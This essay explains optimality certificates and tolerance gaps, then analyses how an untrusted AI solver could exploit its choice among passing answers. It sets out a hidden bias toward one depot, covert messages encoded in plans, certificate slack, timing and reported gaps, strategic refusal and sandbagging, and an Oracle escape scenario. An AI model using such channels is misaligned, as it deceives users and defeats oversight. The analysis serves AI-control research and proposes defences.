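# Residual solver freedom: what an untrusted AI can do when many solutions pass the same optimality check

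## What does a certificate of optimality prove, and what does it leave open?

Residual solver freedom is a solver's power to choose among answers that would all pass the user's check. In mathematical optimisation, a solver is a program that searches for the best of many permitted choices, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes or the schedule of power stations that meets demand at the lowest cost. Some solvers also return a proof that no better answer exists, and anyone who can check the proof no longer has to trust the solver about the quality of the answer. But if a thousand plans share the lowest cost, the proof applies equally to all of them, and the solver decides which one the user receives. That may matter little when the solver is ordinary software with no stake in the outcome, but it becomes a security question when the solver is an AI system whose aims its users cannot verify.

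### Bounds and certificates

An optimisation problem consists of constraints and an objective. A feasible solution meets every constraint. The objective gives each feasible solution a value, which here we always minimise. An optimal solution is a feasible solution with the lowest possible value. A lower bound is a number that no feasible solution's value can fall below. The gap is the difference between the current solution's value and the highest lower bound the solver has proved. If the gap is zero, the solution is optimal.

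The claim that a plan costing 100 is optimal has two parts, and the second is harder to check. The first is that the plan is feasible and costs 100, which we can check by testing the constraints and adding up the costs. The second is that no feasible plan costs less than 100, which is a claim about every feasible plan, including those nobody has examined. A certificate is data that lets a simple trusted program, the checker, confirm the second part without repeating the search.

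Certificates are not limited to optimisation. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and returns an output y with a witness w. The checker accepts if w proves that y is a correct output for x. One of the paper's examples is the extended Euclidean algorithm for greatest common divisors. Given 91 and 35, it returns 7 and the equation 7 = 2 × 91 − 5 × 35. The user can see that 7 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that any common divisor must also divide 7, so none is larger. The developers of LEDA, a library of algorithms, adopted this approach around 1995, and according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) they argued that their checkers were simple enough to be evidently correct.

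The definition allows any correct output. Two numbers have only one greatest common divisor, but an optimisation problem often has several optimal solutions.

### Twenty deliveries

Suppose a firm has 20 deliveries to make, and either of two depots, A or B, can make each one. In Case 1, every delivery costs 5 from either depot. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to divide the deliveries between the depots, and each costs 100 in total.

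Nobody has to list a million plans to prove that none is cheaper. The proof comes from linear programming, which deals with problems whose objective and constraints are all linear. Each such problem, the primal, has a partner, the dual:

The primal problem is to minimize c·x over x ≥ 0 with Mx ≥ b. The dual problem is to maximize b·y over y ≥ 0 with Mᵀy ≤ c.

For any feasible x and y, b·y ≤ (Mx)·y = x·(Mᵀy) ≤ c·x, so every feasible y gives a lower bound on the cost of every feasible x. By the duality theorem, if an optimal solution exists, some feasible y gives a bound equal to its cost. An optimal primal solution and an optimal dual solution together are therefore enough to verify the optimum of a linear program, as Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) observe in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*.

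Their worked example is to minimise 2x + y subject to 5x − y ≥ 2 and 3x − 2y ≤ 1. Subtracting the second constraint from the first gives 2x + y ≥ 1, a lower bound that holds for every feasible pair. The point x = 3/7, y = 1/7 meets both constraints and gives 2x + y = 1, so it is optimal. The certificate consists of the two multipliers, 1 and −1.

In the delivery problem, the dual has one value per delivery, and the only requirement is that this value must not exceed what either depot charges. If every value is 5, forty comparisons confirm that none is too high, and one addition gives 100. This proves that any plan costs at least 100, because it pays at least 5 for each of the 20 deliveries. Linear programming also allows solutions that are meaningless here, such as depot A making half a delivery. But allowing extra solutions cannot raise the minimum, so a lower bound that holds with them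 also holds for whole deliveries.

### Integer programs and the gap

The delivery problem is unusual in that a whole-number solution attains the linear program's bound. In most problems with whole-number requirements, called mixed-integer programs, no whole-number solution does, so the solver has to do more work. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from the maker of a leading commercial solver, describes the usual method, branch-and-bound. The solver first drops the whole-number requirements and solves the resulting linear program, called the relaxation. If a variable that must be whole comes out at 5.7, the solver creates two new problems, one in which the variable is at most 5 and one in which it is at least 6, and treats each the same way. Repeating this builds a tree of subproblems.

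At any moment the solver has two numbers. One is the cost of the incumbent, the best whole-number solution found so far. The other is the lowest relaxation value among the current leaves of the tree, which is a lower bound on everything. If a leaf's relaxation already costs more than the incumbent, nothing beneath it can be an improvement, and the solver abandons it. The two numbers approach each other, and the solver reports how far apart they are. Gurobi's *MIPGap*, the reference page for the relevant setting, gives the formula

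gap = |incumbent − bound| / |incumbent|

and a default tolerance of 0.0001, or 0.01%. Once the gap falls below the tolerance, the solver stops and reports an optimal result.

A certificate for such a run has to cover the whole tree. Cheung and colleagues designed a format, VIPR, that flattens the tree into a list of statements that a checker can verify in order. They illustrate it with the system 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1, 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≤ 2, −x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 3, which has fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. If x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, the left side of the first constraint cannot reach 1. If x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1, the left side of the third is at least 6, which exceeds its limit of 3. If x₁ ≥ 1, the second constraint gives x₂ ≥ 1/4, so x₂ must be at least 1 because it is whole, but the second and third constraints together rule that out. Each step is a line in the file, with the multipliers that justify it. A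 proof that no plan costs less than 100 has the same form, but ends with that bound instead of a contradiction.

Cheung and colleagues compared the time needed to solve problems from the literature with the time needed to check the resulting certificates. On 39 of the easier problems, which the solver could finish within an hour with or without certificates, it took 23 seconds on average without writing a certificate and 48 seconds with one, and the checker took 11.5 seconds. On 13 numerically difficult problems, the figures were 23, 41 and 5 seconds. Checking was usefully faster than solving, but not dramatically so. The difference can be much larger for individual problems. For one test problem, a clean-up program reduced a certificate from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes by removing redundant lines, because the first relaxation had already supplied the final bound and the rest of the search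 had gone into finding a solution to match it.

Cheung and colleagues note that short certificates may not exist for integer programs. For a very large problem, producing the proof can also take a great deal of computation. The University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* reports that solving a well-known test problem, which asks for the shortest tour through 85,900 points, took about 136 years of processor time. The research team published separate checking code, Waterloo's *Concorde TSP Verification Code* (2007), so others can test the proof without redoing the search.

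Certificates of this kind have moved from research prototypes into a released solver. SCIP, an academic solver, can now optionally write VIPR files, and *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) reports that writing and checking them adds no more than the solving time. One of the available checkers has been formally proved correct. Besides leaving open the choice among solutions, acceptance has two limits. First, SCIP simplifies a problem before solving it and cannot yet certify that step, so the proof of the bound applies to the simplified problem, while the check on the final solution's feasibility uses the original. Second, as *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out, a VIPR check establishes a result only for the integer program written in the file. It does not show that this program describes the user's actual problem,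 and the paper uses a separate checker for that.

### What a tolerance lets in

Case 2 changes one number in the example, so that a delivery costs 5 from depot A and 6 from depot B. Sending every delivery from A costs 100, and every other plan costs more. The same dual values, 5 for each delivery, prove that no plan can cost less than 100, because 5 is no more than the cost of a delivery from either depot and the values still add up to 100.

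If the user insists on a gap of zero, the solver has no choice, but users seldom do. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* advises a positive tolerance for real applications, since computers work with finite precision and closing the last fraction of a per cent can take a long time. The solver often finds the best solution early, perhaps while the gap is still 40%, and spends the remaining hours raising the bound to meet it. When it stops within the tolerance, its claim is only that no other solution would improve the incumbent "by more than the optimality gap", in the words of Gurobi's *Solution Pool*.

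With a tolerance of 2%, the user accepts any plan that costs at most 102. Each delivery moved from A to B adds 1 to the cost, so an accepted plan has at most two deliveries from B. One plan has none, 20 have one, and 190 have two, for a total of 211. With a tolerance of 5%, up to five deliveries can move, and the total is 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 = 21,700.

| Cost from A / from B | Tolerance | Highest accepted cost | Plans that pass |
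|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 0 | 100 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 / 6 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 / 6 | 2% | 102 | 211 |
| 5 / 6 | 5% | 105 | 21,700 |

These counts are the same whether one measures the percentage against the bound or, as Gurobi does, against the incumbent, but they grow rapidly with problem size. With 40 deliveries instead of 20, about 1.2 billion plans pass at the same 5% tolerance. A small tolerance does not guarantee a small count. At Gurobi's default of 0.01%, only the cheapest plan passes in Case 2, because the next cheapest costs 1% more. But if depot B charged 5.0005 instead of 6, all 1,048,576 plans would pass at the default, although only one would be optimal.

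The acceptable set contains every solution that the checker would accept, given a suitable certificate. With a tolerance of zero, it is the set of optimal solutions. With a positive tolerance ε, it also contains every feasible solution within ε of the optimum. Residual freedom is the solver's power to choose which member of the acceptable set it returns. In Case 1, the solver can choose among a million plans. In Case 2, it can choose among 211 plans with a 2% tolerance and has no choice with a tolerance of zero.

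The checker described so far confirms that the plan is feasible, that the bound holds and that the plan's objective value is close enough to the bound. It performs the same steps whether one plan or a million would pass, so its result doesn't show whether other acceptable plans exist. Proving that an optimum is unique requires a further proof, called a uniqueness certificate, which solvers do not normally supply.

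### Ties, tolerance and relabelling

The two cases show different sources of residual freedom. Exact ties, as in Case 1, are a property of the problem, so further computation cannot remove them. They are common in practice. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) cites several earlier studies that found multiple optimal solutions, sometimes many, in standard test problems and in kidney exchange. A kidney exchange matches patients who have a willing but incompatible donor with one another's donors, usually to maximise the number of transplants. Different matchings can reach the same maximum but include different patients.

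A user who sets a tolerance gives the solver extra freedom in exchange for a faster answer. The user could in principle remove that freedom by allowing more computation, until the gap reaches zero and only the ties are left. Unlike a choice among ties, this freedom can also cost the firm money. If the solver picks one of the other 210 plans in the 2% case, the firm pays 101 or 102 for what it could have had for 100.

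Some solutions differ only in how they label identical things. Suppose the program must also record which of two identical vans makes each delivery from depot A. The plan that serves all 20 customers from A then has 1,048,576 descriptions. Swapping van 1 and van 2 throughout a description changes the file but not which goods travel together, so there are only 524,288 different ways to load the vans. Solvers routinely use such symmetries to save work. Gurobi's preliminary reductions may discard feasible solutions as long as at least one optimal solution remains, and its routine for collecting several solutions drops any that it counts as equivalent to one it already has. Some rule of this sort is necessary when variables can take fractional values, because any point on the line between two solutions may also be a solution, which makes the count infinite.

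The number of distinct solutions therefore depends on which differences matter. Customers will notice which depot serves them. They won't notice which number their van has in the file, but someone who reads the file might.

### Who makes the choice

Users already accept answers from AI systems because the answers pass an automatic check. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which language models propose computer programs and automated evaluators verify, run and score them. One of these programs helps to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google says the program had been in production for over a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. In July 2026 Google opened the system to all its cloud customers. The customer supplies a starting program and a deterministic script that scores every candidate (Nawalgaria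 and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The logistics firm FM Logistic told Google that it had used the system to improve warehouse routing by 10.4%.

Such a script is a weaker check than an optimality certificate. It confirms that a program achieves a certain score but gives no bound on what a better program might achieve, so the customer doesn't know how far the answer is from the best or how many others would have scored as well. Customers have other defences. Google DeepMind stresses that the output is code that people can read, and the software company JetBrains told Google that its engineers are still responsible for the review and the decision to release.

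A machine-checked proof supplies what the script lacks. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presented results from an internal version of its Astra model, which also wrote out each argument for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. One of the ten results determines the largest possible volume of a certain kind of convex body in every dimension, which is a claim of optimality. But a proof that Lean accepts is one of many that would establish the same theorem.

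An ordinary solver also has to choose among optimal solutions. According to Gurobi's documentation, the solutions a run finds depend on the exact path of the search, and different parameter settings can lead to different ones. For fixed settings the choice is usually deterministic. Demeulemeester and colleagues give the example of a school with three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will come only together. The school can fill the places in four ways, by taking the twins and any one of the other three applicants, or by taking those three without the twins. The researchers tested two commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, under default settings. Both always chose the three single students, whatever the order of the variables, and the researchers could see no clear reason why. The twins never got a place, although a lottery could have given every applicant a 60% chance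 of one.

So an honest solver's choice can be unfair, and a user who cares about fairness has grounds to control it. But any benefit to one party is an unintended by-product of the order of the solver's internal steps, which its programmers chose for speed. The designers of certificates had this kind of solver in mind. Cheung and colleagues write that their motive is to catch errors and need not involve any inherent distrust of solvers. Certificates serve that motive well, because a bug that leaves the answer feasible and provably optimal still gives the user what they asked for.

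An adversarial solver can base its choice among optimal solutions on facts outside the problem, and can lean the same way in every problem it receives. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) raises this worry about AI systems generally, because a misaligned system could choose correct solutions that do harm when a task has many correct solutions. In Case 1, a solver that breaks ties by taking the last depot on its list will send all 20 deliveries from depot B. A solver with a hidden interest in depot B's business will return the same plan, with the same twenty fives as proof that no plan is cheaper.

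## What can an untrusted solver do with the choice?

A solver that returns the all-B plan because it favours depot B uses its choice to bring about an outcome. It could also send a message by letting each delivery's depot stand for a 0 or a 1. *Unexploitable search* defines both threats for AI systems in general, and the definitions apply to certified optimisation with one adjustment.

### A hidden aim and a covert message

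The definitions start from a task x, an answer y and a known reward R(x, y) between 0 and 1. Efficient methods usually can't find the best possible answer, so Pfau and Irving compare the AI with an agent A* whose average reward, over the tasks it is likely to meet, is close to the best achievable. The AI's own average must come within some ε of that. Subject to this condition, it may pursue either of two goals:

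- **A hidden aim.** There is a second reward S, unknown to the user, and the AI picks answers that score highly on it.
- **A covert message.** The AI holds some bits z that are independent of the task, and it picks y so that someone who sees y can recover z. The measure of success is the Shannon capacity of the channel from z to y, which is the number of bits per answer that the channel can carry reliably.

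The adjustment is needed because the definitions only require an AI to do well on average, so it can do very badly on a rare task and make up for it elsewhere. A checker is stricter because it tests every answer separately. To fit the checker into the definitions, let R be 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for anything else. Every plan the firm uses must then be within the tolerance, and the solver can lose reward only by failing to supply such a plan. A slack of 1% in the average lets the solver refuse one task in a hundred.

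In Pfau and Irving's main example, a researcher asks an AI which experiments to run first, and the AI gives sound advice but systematically leaves out problems that the researcher has overlooked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also tested for sabotage of safety research, in frontier models working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. One commenter on *Unexploitable search* objected that Pfau and Irving's example shows ordinary underperformance, often called sandbagging. The commenter argued that a judge would prefer advice that mentions the problem to advice that doesn't, so a better reward would remove the incentive to leave it out. The commenter preferred the example of an answer that does well on everything anyone can check but also adds a security flaw or subtly pursues a side objective.

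In certified optimisation, the tolerance is the limit on sandbagging. At zero, the solver can serve a hidden aim only by choosing among ties.

### Does blocking the message also block the aim?

Pfau and Irving care mainly about hidden aims, but a definition of that threat has to mention S, which the user doesn't know. A covert message can be defined without S, so a defence against messages could work without anyone guessing the AI's aims. Pfau and Irving treat protection against hidden aims as roughly a corollary of this defence, on the grounds that an AI that cannot use its answers as a high-capacity channel will find it difficult to optimise anything else through them. They don't prove this, and it is worth testing.

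The claim holds when the capacity is close to zero. Suppose a solver can behave in two ways, either as an honest solver would or in the service of a hidden aim. It could then send a message by switching between them, with honest behaviour for 0 and the hidden aim for 1. The more the two behaviours differ, the more reliably a reader can tell them apart. A limit on capacity is therefore also a limit on how much they can differ. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a number. If the channel can carry at most C bits per answer, switching to the hidden aim can raise the expected value of S by at most

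√(2 ln 2 · C) ≈ 1.18 √C

as a fraction of the whole range of S. A capacity of 0.01 bits allows a gain of at most 12% of the range, and 0.0001 bits allows 1.2%.

At one bit, the formula gives a bound above 100%, so it rules nothing out. A tighter inequality would not help. Suppose the acceptable set contained only two plans, one serving every customer from depot A and the other serving every customer from depot B. The choice between them carries one bit, and it gives depot B either all of the business or none. A capacity limit therefore protects against hidden aims only if it is well under one bit per answer.

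The claim is also about how much the solver *could* send, which may be far more than it does send. A solver that returns the all-B plan every day sends no message, because the plan doesn't depend on any z. A user who looked for hidden aims by measuring how much information the plans carried would find no sign of one, even though depot B was getting everything.

A large capacity does not imply a large hidden gain either. The solver can use the numbers of the two identical vans to encode a message, but the numbering makes no difference to depot B. Sending a message also requires an accomplice who sees the file and knows the code. The solver can pursue a hidden aim without one, because the deliveries themselves bring in the business.

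### The delivery example in numbers

The table shows both threats for the plans that pass in each version of the example. A random plan is drawn with equal probability from all the plans that pass.

| Cost from A / from B | Tolerance | Plans that pass | Bits per plan | Bits per year, one plan a day | B's deliveries, random plan (average) | B's deliveries, solver favours B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
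| 5 / 5 | 0 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 7,300 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 / 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 / 6 | 2% | 211 | 7.7 | 2,818 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 5 / 6 | 5% | 21,700 | 14.4 | 5,258 | 4.6 | 5 |

When the depots charge the same, the solver's bias doubles depot B's business, from 10 deliveries to 20. When B is more expensive, the bias gives it little more business than a random choice would, because most of the plans that pass lie at the edge of the tolerance. Of the 211 plans within 2%, 190 use depot B twice, so B gets almost all of its business from the tolerance itself.

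Anyone counting deliveries would easily notice a solver that sends all 20 from B every day. A more careful solver could pick at random among the tied plans that give B at least 12. There are 263,950 of these, a quarter of the total, so no single day would look odd. Depot B would get 12.9 deliveries a day on average, or about 1,045 a year more than a lottery would give it. The solver could also use its choice among these plans to send messages of 18 bits, compared with 20 bits if it used all the tied plans.

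Ten days of records should be enough for the firm to detect a solver that favors depot B, provided that someone is watching B's share and that an honest solver would behave like a lottery. A fair lottery would give B at least 12 deliveries on ten days in a row about once in a million attempts. But ordinary solvers lean too, as the two commercial ones did against the twins, so a persistent lean is only weak evidence of a hidden aim.

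At five bits per letter, the solver can send a four-letter message with 20 bits a day. Over a year, that adds up to 7,300 bits, or 1,460 letters, which is about a page of text. With ties, the code is simple because the solver can set one bit with each delivery. With 211 plans, the solver and the reader need a shared numbering of the plans. One plan can carry seven whole bits, since 128 is the largest power of two below 211, and the solver can approach the full 7.7 bits per plan only by spreading a message over several days.

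These figures are upper limits for a reader who sees the whole plan. Someone who sees only how many deliveries came from B can distinguish 21 outcomes in the tied case, which is 4.4 bits. A customer who knows only which depot served them gets one bit. If a dispatcher later changes some of the deliveries, the solver has to repeat information so that the message can still be read, which lowers the rate.

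Real outputs can leave the solver much more choice. Pfau and Irving expect thousands of free bits in practical applications, and mention hundreds of lines of code in which a model could vary whitespace, comments and variable names. Most of those bits don't affect what the program does, so they are more useful for passing messages than for pursuing hidden aims.

### Measuring exposure to a named harm

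A user who fears a particular bias can measure how far the solver could push it. Let g be the quantity the user is worried about, such as the number of deliveries from depot B. The user adds a constraint to the original problem that the cost must not exceed the highest accepted cost, then solves it twice, once to minimise g and once to maximise it. The two results are the lowest and highest values of g that the solver could produce without failing the check.

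The range for depot B is 0 to 20 when prices are equal, and 0 to 2 when B's price is 6 and the tolerance is 2%. In an electricity market, each power station's earnings are an obvious quantity to test.

The user doesn't have to trust the solver for this, because a certificate can prove that g cannot go above one number or below another, as it can for any other bound. A dishonest solver could exaggerate the exposure by returning a looser bound than necessary, but it could not make the exposure look smaller than it is. Finding both bounds means solving two further problems, each of which may be as hard as the original. If that would take too long, the linear relaxation gives a wider range that is still valid and usually much quicker to compute.

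The user can ignore the issue if the range is narrow. If it is wide, they can add a limit on g to the problem, such as "at most 12 deliveries from B", and solve again.

All of this requires the user to think of g first. Checking every possible quantity would not help, because every plan is the best possible one for some aim. For any plan in the tied case, we can define a score that adds a point for each delivery made from the same depot as in that plan and subtracts a point for each that isn't. That plan scores 20, and no other plan scores more than 18. A test of all such scores would always find the user fully exposed to every one of them, so the result would be useless. The user needs a short list of quantities that matter, and the solver may know of some that the user doesn't. For example, one customer may be about to become a competitor, or the road from depot A may be about to close.

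Small daily exposures can also add up. Pfau and Irving focus mostly on aims that span many queries, in settings where no single bad answer is a disaster. Two deliveries a day come to 730 a year, so a user who tests each day's plan and finds the range tolerable should multiply it by the number of days before dismissing it.

### How much can one bit do?

Commenters on *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) disagreed about how dangerous an untrusted solver is when it has almost no choice left. Fischer imagines a powerful system, the Oracle, that finds very good answers but may select them for a purpose of its own. He proposes adding a randomly drawn condition that rules out almost all of the good answers, so that the Oracle has only a few left to choose from.

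The writer Gwern replied that a single binary choice might be enough. In Gwern's scenario, a user asks for a plan to cure cancer by large-scale computation. The plan needs a database, and it would be sound with either MongoDB or PostgreSQL. But MongoDB, on Gwern's account, shipped with default passwords, a mistake that PostgreSQL's developers had corrected in the 1990s. An Oracle whose goal is for copies of itself to escape recommends MongoDB every time and gives true reasons for the choice. Eventually someone forgets to change the password, and outsiders download the Oracle along with everything else.

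Another commenter answered that this is "an important bit", which the Oracle would not control. If the random condition leaves two complete plans, the Oracle can choose between them, but it cannot choose which feature they differ in, and both may use the same database. Fischer agreed, and added that measuring optimisation in bits is subtler than it first appears.

Suppose half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB. An Oracle that controls the database decision can get MongoDB every time. An Oracle that chooses between two random plans can get it only when at least one of them uses it, which happens three times in four. The reply is right about this case, but three in four is not very reassuring.

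Controlling one chosen bit gives a solver more power when a single decision settles the matter, as the database does in Gwern's story, but choosing between random candidates can be worth more when the aim depends on many small decisions. In the example of the tied deliveries, the hidden aim might be to give depot B as many deliveries as possible. A solver that controls one delivery and leaves the rest to chance gives B 10.5 deliveries on average. A solver that chooses the better of two random plans for B gives it 11.25 on average, because it benefits from the differences between the plans across all 20 deliveries.

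For any harm that either happens or doesn't, if a fraction p of the acceptable answers would cause it, the chance that at least one of N random candidates would do so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than N × p. Letting the solver choose between two candidates therefore at most doubles the risk. Doubling a one-in-a-million risk is harmless. Doubling a one-in-four risk is serious, but the one-in-four risk the user already faces from a randomly picked answer is a bigger problem than the solver's choice.

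I think this is the real disagreement between Gwern and Fischer. Gwern argues that computer systems are normally insecure, so p is high for any ambitious plan, and even a perfectly neutral Oracle would be dangerous. Fischer replies that carelessness and human attackers are easier to defend against than a superintelligent adversary, for instance by keeping the Oracle's machine off the internet and running the plan on a different one. The post also limits its proposal to goals that most acceptable answers would achieve safely. A single random bit adds little when a goal meets that condition; otherwise, the user first has to fix the specification, for example by requiring a unique password on every database.

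### The certificate, the clock and the gap

Besides the plan, the solver chooses the certificate, when the answer arrives and, within the tolerance, how small a gap it proves. These choices don't change which depot serves a customer, so they matter mainly as a way to send messages, and they can carry more information than the plan does.

The certificate in the delivery example is a list of 20 values, none above 5. If the user requires a gap of zero, the values must add up to 100, so each must be exactly 5 and the solver has no freedom. If the tolerance is instead 2% of the plan's cost and the solver returns the cheapest plan, at 100, the values need to add up to at least 98. The solver can then take up to 2.00 off the total and spread the reduction over the 20 values as it likes. If it writes the values to two decimal places, it can do this in about 10^28 ways, which is 93 bits, compared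 with 7.7 bits for the plan itself.

Certificates for integer programs leave a solver even more freedom, because a valid file can contain lines that the proof doesn't need. Cheung and colleagues' clean-up program removed gigabytes of them. A dishonest solver could use such lines for true but irrelevant statements of its choosing.

The remedy is to discard the certificate once the checker has read it. The checker reports only whether it accepts, and nobody else sees the certificate. A firm that has to keep certificates for an auditor can lock them away, or have a trusted program rewrite them in a standard form that leaves the solver no choices. The checker must also withstand malicious certificates, since one that exploits a bug in the checker would defeat these safeguards.

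Mathematics is harder to protect in this way, because people usually want to read the proof. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* thought machine-checked proofs were among the safer things to request from an Oracle, provided that extra conditions left the Oracle only a couple of bits of choice over which proof to return.

The solver can also send information through the time it takes to answer, which is a simpler channel. If it may take up to an hour and the user records the arrival time to the second, there are 3,600 possible times, or 11.8 bits. The same discussion includes the obvious remedy, which is to release every answer after a fixed time, though the user must then always wait the full period. This hides the running time only from people who see just the output, so the user also has to keep away anyone who can watch the machine's load.

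The solver can also send a small amount of information through the reported gap. If the tolerance is 2% and the log records the gap to the nearest 0.01%, there are 201 possible entries, which can carry 7.7 bits even without the certificate. Recording only "within tolerance" removes this channel.

The gap also affects how much choice the solver has over the plan. More computation narrows that choice only if the solver uses it, and an untrusted solver decides how hard to search. It can report after a week that it still hasn't closed the last 2%, and the user can't easily tell whether the problem is difficult or the solver has stopped trying. If the user then accepts the 2% gap, the solver can choose among 211 plans, whereas closing the gap would have left only one.

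### Refusal

The solver's last choice is whether to answer at all. One commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* pointed out that an Oracle that decides when to answer can send one bit per query, and wondered whether it could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less". At one query a day, sending a kilobyte would take about 22 years. Fischer thought the danger could be much worse if the Oracle tricked users into asking many questions or relaxing the conditions.

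If N plans pass the check, the solver can return any one of them or refuse, so it has N + 1 possible outputs and a capacity of log₂(N + 1) bits. Refusal becomes important only after the user has removed nearly all the other options. With 211 plans, it adds less than a hundredth of a bit, while with one plan, it raises the capacity from zero to one bit.

A user can penalize refusals. Suppose the firm replaces any solver that refuses more than one query in a hundred. A solver that stays within that rate can convey at most 0.08 bits per query, or about 29 bits a year, because nearly all of its outputs have to be the same symbol. But the firm needs to be fairly sure that the problems are solvable, or it will keep replacing honest solvers that refuse unsolvable problems.

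Relaxing the conditions after a refusal is the more dangerous mistake. One commenter suggested starting with conditions so strict that nothing passes, then loosening them gradually until a proof appears. Fischer warned that a deceptive Oracle could withhold answers until the conditions were loose enough for the answer it wanted. As a defence, the post proposes putting the same question to several Oracles and retraining or scrapping any that stay silent where another succeeds. This fails if every sufficiently capable Oracle adopts the same strategy. To do so without being caught, they would have to predict which questions people could settle without them, and Fischer thinks that coordination would be demanding. A firm with only one solver can't use this defence, but it can still fix its conditions in advance and keep to them.

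Refusal can also serve a hidden aim, because the deliveries still have to be assigned when no plan arrives. Suppose depot B charges 6 and the tolerance is zero, so that only the all-A plan passes. If the dispatcher splits the work evenly on days without a plan, a solver that favours depot B can refuse, and B will get 10 deliveries at an extra cost to the firm of 10. The firm can reduce the incentive to refuse by choosing a fallback that gives B nothing, but it still cannot make the solver hand over the only plan that passes.

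## How much has the choice among near-optimal solutions mattered in electricity markets?

In electricity markets, the choice among near-optimal solutions can matter even when the solver is honest. Grid operators in several American markets plan each day with ordinary commercial solvers, which stop when they find a schedule that is close to the cheapest. Many other schedules would cost almost the same, but how much each power station's owner earns depends on which one the solver returns. Researchers have measured these differences in earnings since the 1990s.

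### From schedule to price

The operator decides which generators will run in each hour of the next day. Each owner submits an offer that gives the generator's costs and its limits, such as its minimum output and how long it must stay on once started. The operator looks for the cheapest schedule that meets demand. This is the unit commitment problem, an integer program because a generator is either on or off. The operator has only a few hours, so the solver runs until it reaches a time limit or proves that its schedule's cost is within a set tolerance of the minimum.

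The schedule then determines the price. The operator holds the on/off decisions fixed and solves the linear program that remains. The program's dual values give the price for each hour, which is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour (MWh) with the generators that are already on. Every running generator receives this price. If the schedule leaves a cheap generator off, a more expensive one may have to supply the next MWh, which raises the price. Switching one generator on or off can therefore change the income of others whose output stays the same.

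The price may not cover a generator's startup cost, so the generator can lose money by following its instructions. Most operators prevent this with a make-whole payment. If a generator's offered costs for the day are C and its revenue is R, it receives an extra max(0, C − R). This brings a loss up to zero and leaves a profit unchanged.

When a single utility owned all the generators, a near-optimal schedule only meant slightly higher costs for that utility. With many owners, the choice of schedule also affects which owners gain and which lose. *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets* (Johnson, Oren and Svoboda, 1997) showed this with a simplified system of 17 generators and demand data from a Californian utility. It used Lagrangian relaxation, the usual method at the time, which drops the constraints that tie the generators together and adds a penalty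 for violating them. The resulting schedules were equally efficient, but the generators' total profits varied by up to 6% because the prices differed, according to a passage that Eldridge and O'Neill (2018) quote in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment*.

### One day in New England

In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008) repeated the exercise at full scale. They used one day's actual offers from 276 generators in New England and calculated profits from the costs in those offers. In a simplified model without transmission limits, the cheapest schedule cost $8,074,003. Lagrangian relaxation with different settings produced eleven other schedules, which cost 0.53% to 1.82% more.

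Without make-whole payments, between 109 and 141 of the 276 generators, depending on the schedule, earned a different amount than they would have under the optimal schedule. The schedule that affected the most generators cost only 1.21% more than the optimal one, while the most expensive schedule affected 128. In one evening hour, all eleven schedules produced a price more than $45 per MWh too high. One generator that sold much of its output in that hour made an average profit of $479 instead of losing $2,387, even though most of the schedules ran it exactly as the optimal one did.

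Make-whole payments reduced the average difference between a generator's profit and its optimal value from $5.57–$73.66 per MWh, depending on the schedule, to $0.29–$0.39 per MWh. But these payments do not reduce windfalls. In each of the eleven schedules, at least one generator's profit differed from its optimal value by at least $23,000, with or without the payments.

Operators were by then moving to branch-and-bound, which usually gets closer to the optimum. On the same simplified problem, it found five schedules before the cheapest one, and the worst of them cost only 0.005% more than the optimum. With make-whole payments, profits in these five schedules were almost the same as in the optimal one. Without those payments, two generators with identical offers each lost $90.70 per MWh under the optimal schedule, but in each of the five earlier schedules, only one of them had that loss and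 the other lost nothing.

The researchers then solved New England's complete problem, which includes buyers' bids, several kinds of reserve capacity and the transmission network. Since buyers can bid, the solver maximises total surplus, the value of the electricity to buyers minus the cost of producing it. The solver passed through 38 schedules before it reached the best one, with a total surplus of $10,873,267. The table shows six of the 38 and includes make-whole payments.

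| Schedule | Shortfall in total surplus | Gap | Average change in profit per MWh | Largest change per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $130,141 | 1.2% | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 17th | $13,987 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20th | $6,768 | 0.062% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 31st | $306 | 0.0028% | $0.01 | $0.73 |
| 34th | $111 | 0.0010% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38th | $0.09 | under 0.000001% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

Better schedules generally brought smaller changes in profit. The average change was at least $0.44 per MWh in each of the first twelve schedules and at most $0.27 in later ones. But an operator who kept the solver running from the 31st schedule to the 34th would have gained $195 in total surplus and raised the average change from $0.01 per MWh to $0.26.

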